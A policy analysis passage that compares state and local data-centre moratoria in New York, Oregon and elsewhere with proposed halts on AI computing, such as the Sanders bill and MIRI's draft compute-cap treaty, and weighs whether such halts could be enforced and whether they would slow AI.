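A state can halt projects that a town has welcomed. Governor Kathy Hochul did this in New York on 14 July 2026 with Executive Order 62, arguing that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The order cites nearly 12 GW of data-centre requests in the state's connection queue, more than 8 GW of which joined in 2025.

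According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the state's environment department must shelve discretionary permit applications to build or expand data centres of 50 MW or more, unless it had declared the application complete before 14 July. Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt, including the state's Empire AI consortium. The pause has no fixed deadline and lasts until the Department of Public Service submits a final environmental study and its findings.

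The study must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. The department must also consider making data centres pay for grid upgrades in advance and contribute to an insurance pool. Like Plattsburgh's tariff for cryptocurrency mines, these payments would protect other customers if a data centre closed early.

Officials may struggle to get the facts they need because detailed figures for individual data centres are often secret or inconsistent. In *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026), Fengqi You, an engineering professor at Cornell University, calls data and transparency the hardest part.

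The study has moved slowly. The Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, issued a draft list of topics on 17 September, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). It gave the public 30 days to comment. In the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026), 56 legislators asked for 120 days and five hearings; the commission added two weeks to the comment period.

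Campaigners at an October rally wanted the state to model its data-centre study on its fracking review, with public hearings and a long comment period, according to readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026). The fracking review took more than six years and ended in a ban. Because the data-centre pause lasts as long as the study, anyone who wants a longer pause has a reason to ask for a more thorough study.

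In readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), 24 groups complain that the draft concentrates on grid connections and neglects bills, air, water and noise. The complaint is partly overstated, because the draft does list noise, water and public health. Their stronger argument is that a utility regulator lacks expertise in pollution and needs the environment and health departments to take part. In mid-November, Earthjustice, an environmental law group, asked for a second technical conference because speakers at the first had assumed that fossil fuels would power data centres until 2035–2040, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026). The debate was still largely about what to study, four months into a pause that Hochul expected to last about a year.

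### The stricter bill, and Oregon's pause

New York's legislature had passed its own moratorium in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The table compares it with three halts already imposed.

| Halt | What officials stop | Smallest site covered | Planned end |
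|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | New applications | 20 MW | After 180 days |
| New York, governor's order | Some state environmental permits | 50 MW | On completion of the study |
| New York, legislature's bill | Some permits | 20 MW | After one year |
| Oregon, governor's directive | Air and water pollution permits | None reported | July 2027 |

The bill exempts projects already under construction, while the order exempts those with complete applications. A 100 MW project with a complete application but no building work could therefore continue under the order but not under the bill. The bill would also create permanent requirements, such as public hearings on individual projects and notices to residents about each site's expected energy and water use.

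Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that on 2 December 2026 the bill had not yet reached Governor Hochul and supporters rallied for her to sign it. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, expects her to veto it by the end of the year.

On 8 September, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, stopped state agencies from approving new leases, sales or rights of way on state property for data centres until 1 July 2027, according to Porter (2026), in *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*. Developers could still use private land, and local officials thought the pause unlikely to slow construction, as OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026) reported two days later.

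In October Kotek closed that gap by telling the state's environmental regulator to pause air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centres until July. She also told it to stop processing requests from cities and counties to renew or change wastewater permits for data centres. Most hyperscale sites can't be built without such permits, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls this a de facto moratorium.

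Kotek tied the end date to the 2027 legislative session, which starts in January, so lawmakers have about six months to pass permanent rules. If they fail, she must extend the pause or let permitting resume. New York has no such deadline. DCD reported in October that a Virginia state senator had proposed a much longer statewide halt of three years.

### When states overrule their towns

State legislatures can also overrule local governments, as West Virginia's did when it forbade them to limit "high impact" data centres. Miklian counts 438 state bills on data centres, nearly all active in 2025 or 2026, but does not separate those that would override local moratoria from those that would restrict data centres.

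So far, governors have gone further than legislatures. Hochul and Kotek both acted without a new law, while the moratorium bills passed in Maine and New York had not taken effect by early December. Halts by order are quick to impose but easy to reverse, as when England's fracking halt was lifted in 2022. Local governments that want data centres have already asked a court to lift Kotek's pause, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026).

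### Jobs, taxes and the next town along

Developers argue that moratoria drive away jobs and tax revenue. Amazon has more than a dozen hyperscale data centres in eastern Oregon, and one of its executives said the state could lose thousands of jobs and billions of dollars of investment because of Kotek's pause. Another complaint was that she had not consulted workers, businesses or towns. Amazon has an interest in giving a high estimate, and Oregon would lose the investment only if the nine-month delay led the company to build elsewhere.

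Suppose a $1 billion data centre would pay a county 1% in property tax, or $10 million a year. A six-month pause that only delays the project would cost the county $5 million once. If the developer left for good, the county would lose $10 million every year. If officials had offered to waive 80% of the tax to attract the project, those losses would fall to $1 million once or $2 million a year. Miklian cites research showing that American governments have often paid companies to choose sites the companies had already chosen.

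Residents reply that they bear the noise and the demand for water and power, while a finished data centre employs few people. This weakens a developer's usual threat to build elsewhere, because opponents want the developer to leave. Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action, a campaign group, thinks the pause is useful mainly because it gives legislators time to pass new laws, including on the secrecy of deals between companies and local officials.

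Members of building unions lose work if projects leave, but they can gain if a pause gives the state time to attach conditions. New York's order asks officials to help towns negotiate for local hiring, apprenticeships, prevailing wages and project labour agreements, which set terms for a whole building site. The legislature's bill would impose labour obligations on data centres of 5 MW or more.

A developer that leaves one town may apply in the next, which must then decide quickly or adopt its own moratorium. The next town may also have fewer residents with time to attend hearings. Nobody has yet traced where refused American projects went, so it is unknown how many moved elsewhere. Developers still have plenty of places to try, because 86% of counties have no recorded restriction, although some of those counties lack the power lines. But Aton reports that the many different local rules make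 the search slower and more expensive, because companies must now lobby hundreds of local governments instead of a few statehouses.

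## Do these precedents apply to a halt on AI computing?

Towns and states have halted data centres mostly to keep electricity bills down and protect land and water. Some politicians and researchers now want a halt that would slow AI. The earlier cases are useful evidence on whether a government can stop new buildings. They are much weaker evidence on whether AI would stop advancing as a result, because companies keep getting more out of the sites they already have.

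### Pausing buildings, capping training, or both

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the main American proposal on 25 March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the country. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 MW that use liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kW to one rack of servers. Unlike New York's order, which exempts projects with complete applications, the bill would stop even buildings already under construction.

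The halt would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, sharing the industry's gains with workers, and protecting utility bills, the environment and nearby communities. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the halt. As with California's nuclear moratorium, anyone who wanted to lift the halt would need to win a vote.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). In March, the Associated Press had considered the legislation unlikely to advance in either chamber (Associated Press, carried by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, and a group of current and incoming House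 members called for its passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. His condition for ending it is much narrower: a law guaranteeing that data centres won't raise electricity rates, according to a Washington Examiner story reposted in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. KSHB's *Hawley introduces legislation to impose one-year moratorium on AI data centers* (2026) reports that on 9 December he introduced a bill for a one-year pause. Bills that don't pass by early January lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them in the new Congress. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres, could veto a moratorium, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

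The European proposal is less developed. *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* (Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues, 2026) calls for a pause until the European Commission shows why Europe needs to triple its data-centre capacity, who would benefit, and how the expansion fits its climate commitments. The paper gives no size threshold or legal text. It also argues that many European data centres are underused. If so, a pause would harm the industry less but also limit computing less.

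A cap on training instead bans any training run that exceeds a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations used to train an AI model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, is an early draft of such a ban.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, has drafted a much broader agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Their main limits are:

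- **Training:** none above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- **Existing models:** no further training above 10²³ FLOP.
- **Chips:** any group more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, must be in a monitored facility within 120 days.
- **Research:** no work on methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

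The table compares what each proposal leaves alone.

| Proposal | New data centres | Training larger models at existing sites | Running existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training cap alone | Allowed | Stopped above the cap | Allowed |
| MIRI draft | Allowed if monitored | Stopped above 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if monitored |

The Sanders bill would let a company with a finished data centre train any model it liked there, although *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Bernie Sanders, describes the bill as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". The precedents on power and planning therefore apply directly to the Sanders bill, but only to part of the MIRI draft.

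### AI data centres compared with mines

| | Bitcoin mine | Ordinary data centre | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hardware | Easy, often in containers | Slow | Slow, because of cooling and fibre |
| Moving the work | Easy | Depends on the customer | Often easy |
| Other uses for the chips | None | Many | Several |
| Typical size | From one machine to 500 MW | 10–25 MW | Can exceed 100 MW |
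| Owners | Many, including households | Many companies | Few at the largest sites |

The largest AI sites should be easier for a government to find than mines. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use. The chip supply is also concentrated. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*), a sum few other companies could match.

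Chips with several uses make a halt harder to define. George and colleagues point out that the graphics processors in AI data centres can also render video or analyse data. An owner could describe a new site as an ordinary cloud facility and later use it for AI. The Sanders bill partly deals with this by testing for dense racks and liquid cooling, which an inspector can see. A developer could still use air cooling and racks of 19 kW, and the government would then have to show that the site was running AI "at scale".

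AI hardware is also worth far more per unit of power than mining machines. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, one megawatt supports about 714 chips worth about $22 million. A megawatt of mining machines at $500 each is worth about $170,000.

Revenue per kWh differs almost as much. The newer mining machine in the Iranian example earns 4.6 cents per kWh. If an H100 rented for $2 an hour, it would earn about $1.40 per kWh. Hydro-Québec's proposed rate for miners, about 14 US cents per kWh, would make that mining machine unprofitable but take only a tenth of the H100's revenue. The high tariffs that discouraged miners would therefore barely slow AI companies, which can also afford longer lawsuits and their own power plants.

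### Can AI work move to another country?

George and colleagues argue that AI data centres are harder to move than cryptocurrency mines but that their emissions are still "highly footloose". A cloud company can send a customer's request to another site in seconds, without shipping any equipment. If one country restricts its data centres, the work and the emissions can move to another.

This is convincing for small jobs, but it has several limits. The other site needs spare chips, which a company already using all of its capacity doesn't have. Large training runs normally need thousands of closely connected chips, so a company can't easily split one across small amounts of spare capacity at many sites. Some customers also need a fast response or must keep their data in the country.

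A pause on new buildings displaces only future ones, which need land, power and a grid connection wherever they go. Relocation would therefore probably be slower than the miners' exodus from China, which George and colleagues estimate offset about a third of that ban's effect within two years. It could eventually be larger, because a site abroad can serve many of the same customers.

The Sanders bill tries to prevent this by barring American companies from exporting hardware for large-scale AI computing to any country without laws comparable to those the bill would require in the United States. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would at first apply to almost every country. China had no similar export ban when it banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and its exports of mining machines rose afterward. An American export ban would depend on Taiwanese cooperation or on how far US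 rules reach abroad, because TSMC makes its chips mostly in Taiwan.

An American halt without China would also have limited effect on the pace of AI worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That estimate assumes American developers stop advancing altogether, which a pause on construction would not require.

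### Why AI would keep improving on a fixed power supply

Existing sites would keep running during a pause on construction, and some have room to grow. Irish data centres, for example, use less than half of their contracted power. Owners can also replace old chips with ones that do more calculations per watt. The Sanders bill bans "upgrading" but doesn't define it, so a court might have to decide whether swapping a broken chip for a newer model counts.

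Better software has a larger effect. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. The table assumes that this trend continues, a government fixes the power supply for AI at 1 GW, and nobody replaces any chips. It starts with a model that takes 90 days to train. The last two columns show how much useful training the industry can do, with the first year set to 1. The final column assumes that power would otherwise have doubled every year.

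| Years after the halt | Days to train the same model | Training capacity with the halt | Training capacity without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 216 |

Under the halt, capacity still grows 27-fold in three years, but growth runs at about 61% of its former speed. The industry reaches 36 times its starting capacity after about three years and three months, instead of two years. If owners could also install chips that did 40% more computing per watt each year, growth would run at about 67% of its former speed.

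The cost of *using* AI is falling even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost $100 would cost about 60 cents two years later. Estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a fall of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics exam and others of up to 1,000-fold.

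Falling prices reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as more work per megawatt. In the same example, if work per megawatt did improve 13-fold a year, growth would continue at 79% of its former speed under a fixed power supply. A limit on power slows growth less when software improves faster.

These calculations may understate the effect of a halt, because researchers need computing power to discover better methods. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the growth of computing "the key to AI progress". If a halt left researchers with fewer chips for experiments, the threefold yearly gain would shrink. Nobody knows by how much, and this is probably the most important unknown in judging how well a building pause would slow AI.

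Falling computing requirements also undermine a training cap. If efficiency triples each year, work that takes 16 H100s today would take about five next year and less than one in three years. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. Its drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the limits from becoming useless.

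### Getting around a 50 MW threshold

Suppose a law stops data centres of 50 MW or more and counts each site separately. A developer who wants 196 MW can build four 49 MW sites and connect them with fibre. This costs more than building one large site, since each site needs its own grid connection and permits, but less than giving up the project. Ireland's regulator bans splitting projects for this reason, and Hydro-Québec had the same worry about cryptocurrency miners.

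| Way around the threshold | What officials would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Four 49 MW buildings side by side | Total power of neighbouring sites |
| Four companies with one parent | Who ultimately controls each company |
| Four unrelated owners with one tenant | Who uses the computers |
| Distant sites joined by fibre | Data speed between sites, and whether they share a job |
| A 49 MW connection plus a gas plant | All power used on site, not only grid power |
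| Newer chips in the same building | Number and speed of chips |

The Sanders bill counts "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common control together, which covers the first two rows of the table. It is unclear whether a fibre cable makes two sites "connected". The MIRI draft is stricter. It counts chips together if they are in the same location, are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job, and it forbids owners to break up or rotate groups of chips to avoid the limit.

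A power threshold is a poor way to limit training even if nobody splits a site. A 49 MW data centre could hold about 35,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so 35,000 would need about eight hours. The next table extends their calculation to other sizes, assuming larger groups of chips work just as efficiently. The last column gives their view of how easily governments could find each site.

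| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Ease of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | Easy |

A site of about 1,000 chips is the difficult case, because it could exceed the limit in MIRI's draft in under two weeks while using no more power than a small factory. Electricity records helped China find large cryptocurrency mines, but they would not distinguish this site from many legitimate businesses. Governments would also need sales records, inspections and informants, which the draft includes.

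### The case that a halt could work

China shut down most of the world's largest cryptocurrency mining industry in about six weeks, even though miners could move their machines and had strong reasons to hide them. The largest AI sites are fewer, bigger and harder to move, and their owners depend on a few chip suppliers. If officials could disconnect mines, they should be able to stop a 1 GW building that takes years to construct. Nuclear moratoria have lasted for decades, and American courts have accepted temporary halts on building. China's ban reduced the two countries' combined electricity use, even though some mining moved abroad.

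Sceptics can argue that the long halts mostly restricted industries with weak economics. California's utilities would probably have built few reactors anyway, whereas AI companies are spending billions every quarter. Governments also want AI for economic and military reasons, and no country gave up comparable power by banning Bitcoin. Even so, Bitcoin mining in China recovered after the ban, though its profits were far smaller than those expected from AI.

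That reply is strong against a voluntary or local halt but weaker against a national law. A company can't secretly build a 1 GW data centre in Ohio, however profitable it would be. The American government could probably enforce a construction pause if Congress passed one, but it is much less certain that Congress would keep the pause in force while other countries kept building.

### The case that it would fail

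Almost every halt has let some of the activity continue. Irish data centres kept expanding under the limits, and some developers shut out of Singapore built in Johor. A halt on AI computing would also have exemptions and push some activity elsewhere, and rapid efficiency gains would let developers do more with the computing they already had. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a national moratorium would be "a blunt and economically costly response" to higher bills (*Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). He preferred making developers pay the extra costs they cause.

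Supporters can reply that these failures came from choices a new law could change. Ireland honoured old contracts, but the Sanders bill would stop work under way, as Spain did with five reactors. Spain's customers then paid compensation for decades, so a strict law could be very expensive. Supporters can also reply that even a partial halt would delay the industry. In the example above, the industry takes more than three years to get as far as it would otherwise have got in two. Hasan's alternative would protect customers from higher bills, but it would not give anyone more time to make AI safe.

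Leakage matters little if a pause is meant to protect a local grid, and more if it is meant to cut emissions. In MIRI's view, a halt on AI computing would fail if even one project anywhere built superintelligence. No moratorium on mines, data centres or power plants has come close to preventing all leakage.

Arms control is a better precedent for the MIRI draft than any planning freeze. The draft borrows inspections and declarations from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but acknowledges that precedent proves only that such measures are possible, not that they will work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons.
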